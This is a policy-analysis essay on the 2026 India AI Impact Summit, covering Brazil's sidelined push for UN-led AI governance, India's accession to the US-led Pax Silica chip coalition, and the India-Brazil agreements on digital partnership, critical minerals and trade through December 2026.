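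Governments at the UN often join a text and publish an explanation of their position, which puts an objection on record without breaking the consensus. Lula could have done the same in New Delhi by saying that Brazil endorsed the declaration as a first step and regretted that it did not mention the UN. This might have irritated India slightly, but it would have done far less harm than refusing to endorse the text. His statements of 21 and 22 February contain no such reservation, which makes it harder for Brazil to show that its endorsement was conditional.

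### Sidelined, or short of support

Dias argues that the summit pushed Brazil's agenda aside. Brazil came to defend multilateralism and build alternatives to the dominance of American technology companies. It secured useful bilateral agreements, but its multilateral aims were "forsaken where it mattered most", in the declaration. She adds that India joined Pax Silica, whose discussions did not include Brazil.

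She relies partly on Zanatta, who attended the summit. In his view, Brazil was looking for partners like itself, with large populations that produce data and culture, money to invest in science, and an awareness of the part they could play in AI supply chains. India seemed to fit, but Zanatta told her that over the previous year Modi had accelerated an industrial policy covering minerals, chips, data centres and training that was "very much aligned" with American wishes. If he is right, the disagreement over the text resulted from an economic choice India had made well before February, so a better speech would not have resolved it.

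The declaration contains none of Brazil's central demands, which supports the main part of this case. The word "sidelined" is less exact, because it suggests that others kept Brazil from being heard. Lula had a prominent seat and a place on the programme. His foreign minister, Mauro Vieira, repeated the call for global AI governance and warned that "we cannot repeat the mistakes of the past" (Udaya News, 2026). *Lula and Macron talk defense, science, tech, and trade* (Verdélio, 2026) reports that Macron discussed AI with Lula on 19 February and invited him to the G7 summit in Evian in June. Before the speech, *Brazil's Lula targets $20bn India trade as he begins Asia tour* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) described Lula's aim as making Brazil a leading voice in the debate. If that was his aim, the summit gave him a good platform.

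Brazil lacked support from the governments that could decide the wording. India controlled the process and wanted as many endorsements as possible, including the American one. Ten other BRICS members had backed a central role for the UN in 2025, and many other developing countries would probably have accepted it, but their numbers would not have helped much because there was no vote on the declaration. They could have withheld their endorsements together until India restored the UN to the text, but neither Görgen nor Dias names a government that tried.

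The summit format also worked against Brazil. Data Privacy Brasil found that New Delhi largely repeated the pattern of earlier summits, with weak institutions, unclear plans for implementing decisions and no binding commitments. The host and agenda change every year, so a proposal for a permanent, UN-led system was always going to fit badly.

Brazil's diplomats probably found the phrase "multistakeholder engagement", which Dias treats as a defeat for Brazil, easier to accept than the absence of the UN. Brazil has its own multistakeholder tradition. In 2014 and 2024 it hosted NETmundial, a conference on internet governance that brought together governments, companies and civil society. Data Privacy Brasil recommends both meetings as a reference for future AI summits.

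At the press conference on 22 February, Lula gave his view of how weaker countries can change such results. Drawing on his years as a trade union leader, he said that a worker who negotiates alone with a company will lose, and that a small country that negotiates alone with a large one will usually get a bad agreement. At factory gates he used to break a single stick and then show that he could not break a bundle. He said that India, Brazil and other countries of the Global South "can and should stand together".

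Lula said he did not press that argument on Modi, and that they kept to trade and bilateral relations and avoided anything that might cause controversy. He told reporters he had not gone into detail about India's agreement with the United States because "that is his matter". He did not specify whether he meant the two countries' trade deal or Pax Silica, which India had joined the day before his meeting with Modi.

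## India between the United States and China, and its entry into Pax Silica

On 20 February, the day after Lula's speech, India joined Pax Silica and agreed an AI partnership with the United States. Görgen sees this as a realignment with Washington at the expense of the Global South, and Zanatta also thinks India's industrial policy follows American wishes. Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) instead present India as a good example of managed interdependence. The record up to December 2026 shows that India moved closer to Washington, but does not yet show that it got better access to chips in return or gave up much freedom to regulate.

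### India's AI strategy

The Indian government prioritizes wide use of AI over owning every layer of the technology. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, said in June 2026 that the benefits come from "diffusion and deployment" in fields such as manufacturing, agriculture, health care and education (Patel, *India Hopeful on Continued AI Access After US Assurance*, 2026). The state can use India's existing digital public infrastructure to deliver AI services in such fields to a very large population.

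The main public programme is the IndiaAI Mission, which began in 2024 and is worth over $1 billion, according to Arab News' *India joins US-led initiative to build secure technology supply chains powering AI* (2026). It gives researchers and companies low-cost access to the shared pool of more than 38,000 GPUs. The government also backs Indian language models such as BharatGen's.

India's weak point is hardware. *India Signs the Pax Silica*, a commentary for the think tank Carnegie India (Bhandari, 2026), points out that India's processing power comes from Nvidia's and Google's chips. India has made progress with its own models and applications, but it has few competitive products among the servers, storage, networking equipment and cloud services that AI also needs. One exception is electrical equipment, where Indian companies are among the world's ten largest suppliers of the backup power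 systems and switchgear that big data centres use.

Private investment plans are far larger than the public budget. Much of the $200 billion that Fortune (2026) reported from the summit is probably Indian money, since Reliance and Adani alone plan to spend about that much. Among foreign companies, Google plans to spend $15 billion on an AI hub in Visakhapatnam, according to *India and the United States*, Raja Mohan's (2026) brief for the National University of Singapore. All these figures are for planned spending, which companies can delay or cancel.

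India also says it wants ties with several powers. Krishnan argued in June that countries should avoid depending too heavily on any one place or supplier. India chaired BRICS in 2026 while working with Washington. In PMIndia's *India-Japan Joint Statement on cooperation in the field of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, India and Japan agreed to strengthen their "resilience and competitiveness" in AI. But Japan is a founding member of Pax Silica, so working with it spreads India's risks less than working with a country outside the group would.

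### What joining Pax Silica commits a country to

Seven countries founded Pax Silica in Washington on 12 December 2025: the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The full text of their short declaration is in Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). The members state that they want to:

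- work together on the whole supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, AI models and software
- reduce "excessive dependencies" and find reliable suppliers
- respond to overcapacity and dumping, meaning the sale of goods abroad at unfairly low prices
- cooperate in enforcing their own rules that protect sensitive technology and infrastructure from outside access or control
- cooperate on the security of investments
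- build trusted communication networks, cables and data centres

The language is soft. Members "encourage", "seek" and "intend", and they take joint action on unfair trade only "as appropriate". They promise to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, but set no chip quota, no budget and no penalty for inaction. The text does not mention China, although its passages on overcapacity and dumping are plainly about it.

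Görgen contrasts an aspirational AI declaration with a "concrete agreement" that will define access to advanced chips, but the two texts are worded more similarly than this suggests. He also describes export controls and coordinated subsidies as the basis of Pax Silica. Its declaration names neither, though the clauses on enforcement and "incentives" leave room for both.

Görgen's case is stronger on what the American government does for members outside the Pax Silica text. According to CircleID, the US State Department has publicly described a "concierge service" for buying advanced American chips. American diplomats would act as business agents for allied countries and help them complete purchases. This could considerably help a government or company competing for scarce chips, even without a guaranteed supply. Görgen gives no example of a purchase made through the service, and he was writing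 only days after India joined.

Analysts also differ on what Pax Silica is mainly for. Raja Mohan describes it as a practical effort to secure the chip industry's raw materials, such as quartz, polysilicon and critical minerals, after shortages in 2025 exposed the world's dependence on Chinese refining. Bhandari argues that it was always more about AI than about semiconductors, which the declaration mentions only once, and sees it as a way to promote American technology over Chinese. India has minerals and industry to offer an effort to secure raw materials, but it is mostly a customer for American technology.

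### Was India the twelfth member?

Görgen calls India the twelfth member of the coalition, but the published lists suggest it was the eleventh. Open Magazine's *India Backs AI Supply Chain Security Push* (2026) reports that just before India joined, the State Department listed nine signatories besides the United States: six of the founders plus Greece, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

India may even have been the tenth, because Free Press Journal's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative, Signs San Francisco Declaration* (2026) includes Greece among ten newer members. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that the State Department announced the accession of ten countries in late June, probably the same ten. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) counts eleven signatories at the pact's launch,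 when there were seven. Some counts may include countries that took part in the December meeting without signing.

Görgen considers India's entry into Pax Silica especially significant because India belongs to BRICS, but the United Arab Emirates, another BRICS member, had already joined.

The pact had grown to 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Members now include the EU, Germany, the Philippines, Kazakhstan and five Latin American countries: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama. Brazil has still not joined. Its absence is more conspicuous now that some of its neighbours are members, but membership is also less exclusive than it was in February.

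### The agreements of 20 February

India was not at the founding meeting, and Indian commentators worried that it had missed a chance to shape the chip supply chain. The American ambassador, Sergio Gor, announced only in January that India would be invited. Krishnan signed for India at the summit, with Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs. Digital India's *India Joins Pax Silica at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), on an Indian government website, called the pact a "coalition" and India's entry a significant milestone in technology cooperation with the United States.

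The timing of India's accession owed much to its wider relationship with the United States. Raja Mohan describes a difficult 2025, with disputes over tariffs and over President Donald Trump's involvement in that May's conflict between India and Pakistan. India's purchases of Russian oil also caused friction. In *India joins U.S. 'Pax Silica' semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions*, Roy (2026) presents the accession as part of the recovery in relations.

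The two governments also agreed a bilateral addendum, the India-U.S. AI Opportunity Partnership. NDTV reports that it covers regulation that favours innovation, the physical basis of AI, and private enterprise. The governments plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips, investment in data centres, and cooperation on access to advanced processors. They also declare that democracies have more to fear from failing to lead in AI than from its rapid progress.

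That position differs sharply from the BRICS statement of July 2025, in which India accepted a central role for the UN and a leading role for governments. The two positions do not formally contradict each other, since a country can support UN rules and still want light regulation at home. But India gave the American text a signing ceremony attended by Sundar Pichai and Sam Altman, and kept the UN out of the summit's main declaration. Raja Mohan, who approves of the partnership, describes India as combining its diplomacy on global governance with a "hard-nosed focus" on its own capabilities.

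In Raja Mohan's account, no other partner can offer India as much computing power, research and commercial innovation as the United States. In return, the United States gets engineers, data, a very large market and an alternative to China for some materials and manufacturing. India therefore had bargaining power, which makes it more surprising that the written promises on chips were so thin.

### The American offer and China's small presence

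American officials came to New Delhi to sell. Michael Kratsios, who led the delegation, recommended strategic autonomy and fast adoption over full self-sufficiency, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He warned that developing countries were falling behind in their use of AI, and announced several programmes to help them buy American systems:

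- The National Champions Initiative will include partner countries' leading AI companies in American export packages.
- The Tech Prosperity Corps, part of the Peace Corps, will send volunteers to help put AI into public services.
- The US Treasury will start a fund at the World Bank, and other American agencies will offer new financing.
- A US standards agency will work on common, secure standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

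For a ministry with little money and few specialists, this was more practical help than the AI declaration offered. The White House also promised that partners could keep sensitive data within their borders. But Brazil's experience with data centres shows that American law can still reach that data if an American company runs the service.

Kratsios presented these purchases as a route to sovereignty. Helberg was blunter, calling digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive" in an online essay and urging countries to rely on strong partnerships with the United States through Pax Silica, according to the Asia Society (2026). Their positions differ mostly in presentation, because under both the partner country builds on American chips and models.

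In their bilateral statement, the United States and India promised a global approach "unapologetically friendly" to entrepreneurship, according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. Washington still rejected global governance of AI but endorsed the voluntary AI declaration.

China endorsed the same declaration but sent only a small delegation to New Delhi because the summit overlapped with its New Year holiday. Given that overlap, the delegation's size is poor evidence of a diplomatic snub. But it meant that American officials faced little direct competition from Chinese ones, and that countries looking for an alternative to American suppliers had fewer chances to discuss one.

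### India, Washington and Beijing after the summit

Pax Silica held its next summit in Washington in late June, where thirty-five countries endorsed a statement on AI opportunity, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The statement closely resembles the India-US partnership of February. In the text, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, the governments support "pro-innovation regulation", investment in data centres and wider access to compute. They also plan to explore ways to "jointly export our AI stack" (a package of technology from chips to applications) to partner countries.

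That last idea could change India's position in the Global South. SCSP's *U.S. India AI and Emerging Technology Compact* (2026), a set of proposals from two US think tanks, recommends a US-India coalition of governments and companies to make the two countries' AI platforms the global standard. If the governments follow this advice, India could end up selling partly American systems to countries such as Uganda and Ghana that came to New Delhi looking for Indian help. Those countries might get better services, adapted to local languages and budgets, but India would be a new intermediary for them rather than a new source of chips.

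In June, four months after India joined Pax Silica, Helberg still described it as a country with "the potential to be a comprehensive partner", according to IANS's *India a key tech partner, says US official after Pax Silica launch* (2026). He spoke of deeper work on chip manufacturing and mineral processing as something yet to come.

India went further on 15 November, when it signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States, the six other founders, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the ten countries agreed on a common framework for identifying technology and infrastructure that need protection. It covers technology that could give a hostile country a military, intelligence or economic advantage, and infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and digital platforms. The countries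 also proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, adoption, supply chains, supply-chain security hubs, and security and resilience.

Free Press Journal, citing the Financial Times, reports that the signatories want a joint list of critical technologies. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow a week later, which put India ahead of several of Washington's formal allies. The plan for a list is better evidence of alignment than the February accession, because the founding text described cooperation in general terms, while a list could eventually affect what Indian companies sell to China or buy from it, depending on what the governments include.

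China's response was hostile. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), from a Chinese state newspaper, accused the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" and politicising the AI supply chain. China was also promoting its own organisation for AI cooperation, WAICO. Countries can belong to both Pax Silica and WAICO, as Kazakhstan does, according to IANS's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026).

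India cannot easily turn away from Chinese suppliers. Business Standard's *The import factor* (2026) described India's membership of Pax Silica as a "new dilemma" because Indian industry still depends on Chinese inputs. Bhandari adds that Indian companies may prefer cheap Chinese hardware even if their government would like them to buy Indian. China's export controls and the American pact therefore put opposing pressures on India.

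India and the United States have also agreed to set rules of origin in their interim trade deal. These rules determine which country a product counts as coming from, and could stop Chinese goods from entering the American market as Indian ones. Bhandari considers the language stricter than that in comparable American deals, but he expects India to hedge against dependence on the United States. If India did exclude Chinese companies from its AI supply chain, he argues, it would do so for its own reasons, as it did with Huawei's telecommunications equipment.

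### Alignment or managed dependence

Brookings and CEPS single out India for building on its digital public infrastructure and serving 22 languages instead of trying to create an entirely independent AI industry. This is a sensible choice for a country that cannot make advanced chips.

But India does less well on their advice to diversify suppliers. Nvidia and Google are separate companies, but both answer to the American government, and Pax Silica deepens India's ties with it. Brookings' March commentary on the summit praises India's strategy without discussing the pact, so it doesn't address Görgen's main objection that India may be managing its dependence well at home while making it harder to escape abroad.

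The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* divides countries in the American system into allies, which help build the technology, and clients, which can buy it but have a more transactional relationship. India is a member, as an ally would be, but still depends on others for advanced chips much as a client does.

Getting more advanced chips, or getting them sooner, would be a sign that India had benefited from aligning with the United States, but its position improved before it joined Pax Silica. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 had put India in a middle tier with restricted access to advanced chips. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, seven months before Pax Silica existed.

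Membership in Pax Silica does not guarantee an exemption from American chip export controls. In November 2026, the United States began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to webindia123's *US tightens export controls on advanced AI chips* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Trump administration tightens AI chip export rules* (2026) explains that the aim was to stop China from using such chips through data centres abroad. India was not on the list, but Singapore was, even though it is a founding member and had signed the San Francisco Declaration only a day before news of the rule. India may have been left off because American officials worry less about chips reaching China through India, not as a reward for membership.

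Neither Bhandari nor Raja Mohan says how many chips India has ordered and received since February, or how long it waited for them. Those figures would be stronger evidence. India is well short of its own GPU target, but the cause could as easily be money, planning or power supply as American policy.

In Washington in June, India raised its fear of being cut off from American technology. Krishnan said afterwards that the Americans had promised not to withdraw technology once they had provided it. "I think that was an assurance," he said. Bhandari had argued in March that the United States would need to make such a promise.

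The assurance is useful but weak. Krishnan was reporting what American officials said, and the June joint statement contains no equivalent clause. The assurance also covers only technology that India already has. Washington could keep its promise and still refuse to sell India the next generation of chips or AI models, which would matter more as the old ones aged.

Supervision of AI chips abroad is also increasing. In December, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI computing would have to use a tool that verifies the identity and location of Nvidia chips, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). US officials could audit the results. The tool checks for smuggling and is not described as able to disable chips, but it would give the US government information about computers in India.

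The bilateral partnership contains the clearest political commitment affecting India's freedom to regulate. In a post quoted by Lokmat Times, Helberg wrote that both countries "pledge to adopt and mainstream" rules that advance innovation and promote investment. Signatories of the June statement only "support the adoption" of such policies. A foreign company could cite India's pledge when lobbying against a strict law.

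The pledge would not stop India from passing a binding AI law. Almost any government can call its rules good for innovation, and the EU has joined Pax Silica despite having such a law. Neither NDTV nor Lokmat Times identifies an Indian rule that changed because of the partnership. A test would be an Indian proposal that large American companies opposed, such as requiring them to pay for training data. If India dropped it under American pressure, that would be much stronger evidence for Görgen and Zanatta's argument than the signing ceremony is.

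On the evidence so far, they are right about the direction of Indian policy, and Brookings and CEPS are right that India could not do without foreign chips. Görgen also claims that India's choice damaged a common front. That is harder to support for February, when developing countries had no joint demand in New Delhi for India to abandon, but it has become more plausible since. Brazil and Indonesia now need American licences for advanced chips and would gain from bargaining together over the terms. India has less reason to join them because it is not subject to the same rule, has its own assurance from Washington and may become a partner in American exports.

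## The India–Brazil agreements of 21 February

Lula's state visit gave Brazil some of what the AI declaration had left out, though only from India. On 21 February the two governments concluded 11 agreements on subjects including minerals, technology, health, education and postal services, according to a Brazilian government count reported in Brazil Reports' *Brazil and India deepen ties with critical minerals deal* (2026). They also issued a joint statement with a passage on AI. But talks on opening the Indian market to Brazilian chicken and eggs collapsed. IntelliNews' *Brazil and India sign critical minerals pact as poultry deal stalls* (2026) ranked that market access among the trip's most commercially significant aims.

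### The joint statement on AI

In their joint statement, Lula and Modi recognised "the central role of existing multilateral initiatives on AI", according to News On AIR's *PM Modi and Brazil President reaffirm resolve* (2026). The statement also lists UN and BRICS texts, which the Indian broadcaster's short summary omits. Unlike the AI declaration announced the same day, the joint statement names the United Nations.

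The word "multilateral" also excludes company-run schemes, which the AI declaration's broader phrase, "existing international and other initiatives", could include. But the joint statement is weaker than the BRICS statement of July 2025, because it gives the central role to a set of initiatives instead of the UN itself, and the word "existing" requires nothing new from any of them.

According to Brazil Reports, the statement also mentions the "equitable distribution of the benefits of AI" and access to the resources needed to develop it. This wording is closer to Lula's complaint about who profits from AI than the AI declaration's clause on affordability is. Neither news account mentions payment for data or limits on large technology companies, so Brazil appears to have made no more progress on its harder demands with India alone than it had at the summit.

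India's acceptance of this wording suggests that it had no objection in principle to naming the UN. The AI declaration more likely omitted the UN because the United States opposed mentioning it, or because India expected it to. But the joint statement is weak evidence of what India would insist on elsewhere, because India gave up very little by recognising existing initiatives.

### The Digital Partnership for the Future

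Lula called the Digital Partnership for the Future the first of its kind for Brazil, according to Planalto. Dias writes in Tech Policy Press that it aims to increase cooperation on digital public infrastructure and AI, including talks on national strategies and large language models. Under the joint statement, the countries may also explore joint projects in areas such as model training and data protection frameworks.

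Both countries have experience to share. India Stack combines a universal digital identity, payments and data-sharing, and Brazil's PIX payment system has spread rapidly. The developers of BharatGen and SoberanIA, the two countries' own language models, could also compare how they collect text and run models on local machines. According to PMINDIA, Modi said the two governments were working towards a Centre of Excellence for Digital Public Infrastructure in Brazil and giving priority to AI, supercomputers, semiconductors and blockchain.

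Shared public systems could replace some of the foreign software that Brazilian public bodies now license, but not the American chips that both countries depend on.

None of these accounts lists a budget, a deadline or a responsible agency for the partnership. The closest thing to supervision dates from July 2025, when, according to PMINDIA, Lula and Modi made digital transformation one of five priorities and told their agencies to report progress to the Brazil-India Joint Commission. India's DigiLocker agreement with Kenya was much narrower but easier to check, because it named a product and an agency to adapt it.

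The two countries also launched the Open Planetary Intelligence Network (OPIN), which would use digital public infrastructure for climate policy. *Brazil and India launch the Open Planetary Intelligence Network*, published by the Brazilian presidency of COP30, the 2025 UN climate conference, lists possible uses including early disaster warnings, payments to small farmers and real-time emissions monitoring. Brazil and India invited partners "across the Global South" to join, which makes OPIN the visit's only digital result designed from the start for a wider group. The announcement does not name another member, a funding source or a first project.

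### Why both sides wanted a minerals deal

Rare earths are a group of 17 elements used in products such as smartphones, electric vehicles and jet engines. Brazil has about 21 million tonnes of them, the largest known reserves after China's. India wants to expand its semiconductor production and depend less on China for critical minerals, a broader category that also includes lithium, nickel and cobalt.

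The memorandum on rare earths and critical minerals is non-binding, according to Newsday (2026). It sets out a framework for cooperation on two-way investment, exploration, mining and uses of AI. Brazil Reports, which quotes the signed document, also lists infrastructure, geological surveys to find the richest deposits, and exchanges between scientists.

A second memorandum covers mining for the steel supply chain, according to the Government of Brazil's *An encounter between India and Brazil is a meeting of superlatives* (2026). The edition.mv article *Brazil, India ink critical minerals deal as leaders meet* attributes increased demand for iron ore to India's construction and industrial growth.

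More ore would not by itself end India's dependence on China. According to *BRICS and India's magnet question* (Sahdev, 2026), India has the world's third-largest rare earth reserves, about 6.9 million tonnes, but produced only about 2,900 tonnes in 2024, against China's 255,000. The main difficulty comes after mining, because the elements occur together and behave so similarly that isolating a pure one can take several hundred rounds of separation. China mines roughly 60% of the world's rare earths, but it does more than 85% of the processing and makes over 90% of rare earth magnets.

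Sahdev blames Indian law for much of the country's failure to build separation plants. India's rare earths are mostly in monazite, a beach-sand mineral that also contains thorium, a nuclear fuel, so atomic energy legislation covered them. India would need somewhere to process Brazilian ore, but the published accounts of the memorandum do not mention a separation plant in either country.

Brazil's reasons were partly diplomatic. In 2025 Trump imposed a 50% tariff on Brazilian exports over the trial of former president Jair Bolsonaro, though he later removed most of the tariffs. Oliver Stuenkel, an international relations professor at the Getulio Vargas Foundation, told Newsday that Brazil and India both wanted more autonomy from China and the United States, and that in such turbulent conditions "the more partners, the better". Another Brazilian scholar, Roberto Goulart Menezes, said that the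 confrontation with Trump had led Brazil to see its minerals as something to bargain with.

The terms of that bargain matter for digital sovereignty because a country that exports ore and buys back magnets or chips is in much the same position as one that supplies data and rents the finished software. In September 2026 the BRICS leaders said that mineral supply chains should bring "value addition" to the countries that hold the minerals, but reports of the February memorandum mention no such promise. India had also joined Pax Silica, which has an interest in secure mineral supplies, on 20 February. Brazilian minerals could therefore end up in an American-led supply chain that Brazil has no part in running.

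### The trade target

On 21 February the agreed target was $20 billion a year in trade by 2030, which Lula said he and Modi had settled on in 2025. Modi spoke the same day of going beyond $20 billion "over the next five years", nearly the same goal with a slightly later date. Lula proposed raising the target to $30 billion, saying that trade was growing so fast that the two countries "should revisit our target".

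India's government later adopted the higher figure. At a meeting in Brasília in late August, senior trade officials from both countries "reaffirmed their shared objective" of $30 billion by 2030, according to Business Standard (2026). The word "reaffirmed" implies an earlier decision, but Modi's remarks show that the leaders had not announced one in February. Correio do Povo's *Brasil amplia comércio com Índia e retoma diálogo sobre tarifaço* still gave the goal as $20 billion that month.

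Trade between India and Brazil passed $15 billion for the first time in 2025, after growing by about 25% in a year. Reaching $20 billion by 2030 would require growth of only about 6% a year, and reaching $30 billion about 15%. In October, Brazil's ambassador expected trade to reach $20 billion soon, according to Amar Ujala's *भारत-ब्राजील संबंधों को नई गति* (2026).

The officials in Brasília wanted the growth to come particularly from medicines, chemicals, engineering goods and machinery, so even full success would be little evidence of cooperation on AI. The growth may also depend on expanding the trade agreement between India and MERCOSUR, the South American bloc that includes Brazil. The existing agreement, in force since 2009 according to IMPRI's *India–Brazil Strategic Partnership (2026)*, lowers tariffs on a limited range of goods. In August the two sides had still not finalised the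 terms of reference for the expansion, according to Prokerala's *India, Brazil aim to expand bilateral trade to $30 billion by 2030* (2026). Officials had drafted them by 1 October.

### What had happened by December 2026

The digital work led to meetings and another agreement. In July, Indian officials described e-Shram, their portal for informal workers, to a Brazilian delegation that wanted to learn from it, according to ANI's *India, Brazil Cooperate on Digital Labour Platforms, Skills* (2026). In August, the two countries' communications ministers signed a memorandum on telecommunications and digital technology that covers digital public infrastructure, cybersecurity and training (IANS, 2026).

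Work on AI seems to have advanced less. After meeting India's commerce minister on 1 October, Brazil's trade minister, Marcio Elias Rosa, still listed AI among areas where the countries could work together, according to IANS's *Exploring deeper cooperation in defence, AI, skills development with India* (2026). He did not mention a joint model or any other AI project already under way. There is no sign that the Centre of Excellence has opened or that OPIN has gained a third member.

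The minerals agreement has a similar record. India's government told parliament in July that it had minerals partnerships with 11 countries, including Brazil, according to ANI's *India Partners with 11 Nations for Critical Mineral Security* (2026). In November, IANS's *India among world's most active in critical minerals race, signs 15 pacts* (2026) summarised a review of India's minerals diplomacy that described lithium exploration in Argentina and possible joint investments in Australia, but no project in Brazil.

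Nine months is too short to expect a new mine, so a fairer test of the Brazilian memorandum is whether a working group has met. India and France signed a declaration on critical minerals in the same month as the memorandum, and their joint working group first met in New Delhi in July, according to ANI's *India-France Critical Minerals JWG* (2026). No comparable meeting with Brazil appears in these reports, though the ambassador said in October that cooperation on minerals was growing.

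### Bilateral deals and a wider coalition

Bilateral agreements can support a coalition. Brazil and India held their July and August digital talks alongside BRICS ministerial meetings in India, which gave them regular occasions to continue the work. A larger MERCOSUR agreement would bring in Brazil's neighbours, and a public digital system that India and Brazil developed together could help countries that cannot afford to design their own. OPIN is the best candidate for this kind of expansion, if the two governments find money and partners for it.

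The minerals agreements, by contrast, suggest bilateral bargaining more than coalition-building. India has signed 15 since January 2025, more than any country except the United States, which signed 41, according to IANS. Its partners include Argentina, Peru, Zambia and Mozambique as well as Brazil, France and the United States. Diversifying is sensible for a buyer, but producers that negotiate with India separately have less power to insist on processing minerals at home than they would together, and Brazil has no special position among them.

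Brazil has also been diversifying its trading partners. "Brazil is not practising an exclusion policy. Brazil is just adding," Rosa said, according to Prokerala's *India highly important trading partner* (2026). Rosa credited the new partners with offsetting the fall in trade with the United States. Trading with them made Brazil less vulnerable to American tariffs but did not commit it to a common position with anyone.

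Goulart described the minerals agreement as "a kind of pilot" before negotiations with Washington, in which Brazil would be the weaker side. If so, Brazil planned to use its experience with India to bargain alone with a much larger country. The next day, Lula warned small countries against doing that.

The agreements gave Brazil things that India could grant by itself, such as a reference to the UN, access to Indian experience and a possible market for minerals. Brazil's larger aims, such as rules for American technology companies or better terms for buying compute, would need many governments to make the same demand. Neither the joint statement nor the digital partnership is known to commit India to making that demand. No coalition existed in February for the agreements to replace, and both governments remained free to join one.

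## The United Nations, BRICS and China's AI organisation, March to December 2026

After New Delhi, Brazil could still pursue its demands at the United Nations, in BRICS and in a new organisation China was setting up, all of which could act without American consent. In July the UN held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and Brazil became a founding member of the Chinese organisation. In September India joined in a strong defence of the UN at BRICS. None of this gave Brazil binding rules for large technology companies.

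### What the UN bodies can do

The Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement, committed governments to a Global Dialogue. The General Assembly created the Dialogue in 2025 through resolution 79/325, which also set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

Under the resolution, the panel's 40 experts serve as individuals rather than as government representatives. They review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and report once a year without prescribing policies. No government or company has to act on their findings. A ministry with few specialists could still use the reports, because most of the other advice it gets on AI comes from companies or governments with a commercial interest.

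The Dialogue is a meeting for governments, companies, civil society and researchers. Its mandate is to "discuss international cooperation", share lessons and help close digital divides "between and within countries", according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. A government that wanted binding rules would have to negotiate a treaty separately, and the United States could refuse to join it.

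The UN therefore offered Brazil the universal membership that Lula had asked for in February, but little power over the companies he had criticised. His remark that the UN produces good diagnoses but lacks the remedy was about wars, but it also describes these two bodies quite well.

### The Geneva session

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its co-chairs were Egriselda López of El Salvador, which belongs to Pax Silica, and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia.

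The co-chairs' summary lists more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* by CADE, a civil society project unrelated to Brazil's competition authority. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. On either count, far more governments took part than the 90 that endorsed the AI declaration, though attending a meeting commits a government to less than endorsing a text.

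Companies and civil society had a place in the main programme. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists three sessions for the first morning: an hour for the scientific panel to present its annual report, two hours for governments and an hour for a "multi-stakeholder" segment. In New Delhi, the organisers had admitted company heads to the leaders' session but kept civil society out.

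The UN process is less of an alternative to multistakeholder governance than Brazil's supporters sometimes imply. CADE lists "multistakeholder engagement" among the summary's recurring themes, and Dias had treated the same phrase in the AI declaration as a defeat for Brazil. But the General Assembly had set the terms for Geneva, with every member state having a say in them, whereas the host set them in New Delhi.

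On development, the co-chairs' summary from Geneva came closer to Brazil's position than the New Delhi AI declaration had. The declaration recognised the importance of affordable access to AI resources, while the summary stressed moving beyond access so that developing countries can build, shape and govern AI themselves. The summary also noted calls for more investment in computing power, data, skills and public institutions.

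But a summary of calls for investment does not oblige anyone to invest. CADE's account also omits two of Lula's main complaints, about payment for data and the market power of large companies.

The South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, focused on money in its Geneva statement, *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It called for "implementation of multilateral commitments, backed by financing & measurable progress". The $3 billion fund that Guterres had proposed in February would be one way to provide that financing.

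In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group, describe the Dialogue as a rare opportunity when other avenues for international cooperation are shrinking. This is a good reason to keep the Dialogue going, even if its first session changed little for countries without compute.

The G7 is an example of the alternative. When France hosted the group this year, it involved Brazil, India, Kenya, South Korea and Egypt throughout the discussions, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The child safety commitments included moving from isolated national rules towards a common framework "among advanced economies". Brazil may well like the content, since Lula had raised the issue of harm to children at the New Delhi summit. But such a framework leaves countries like Brazil to adopt or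 ignore standards that others have written.

### BRICS under India's chairmanship

BRICS offers the best test of why the AI declaration left out the UN. The United States is not a member, and the group decides by consensus, so India could have blocked or weakened Brazil's language if it objected to it in principle.

BRICS foreign ministers met in New Delhi on 14 and 15 May but could not agree on a joint communiqué because of differences over the war involving Iran, so India issued a chair's statement. According to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*, the statement called for international cooperation to make AI resources more accessible. It also backed putting the 2025 BRICS statement on AI into practice. The 2025 statement calls the UN central to AI governance, so India reaffirmed a position that was absent from the AI declaration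 it had published three months earlier.

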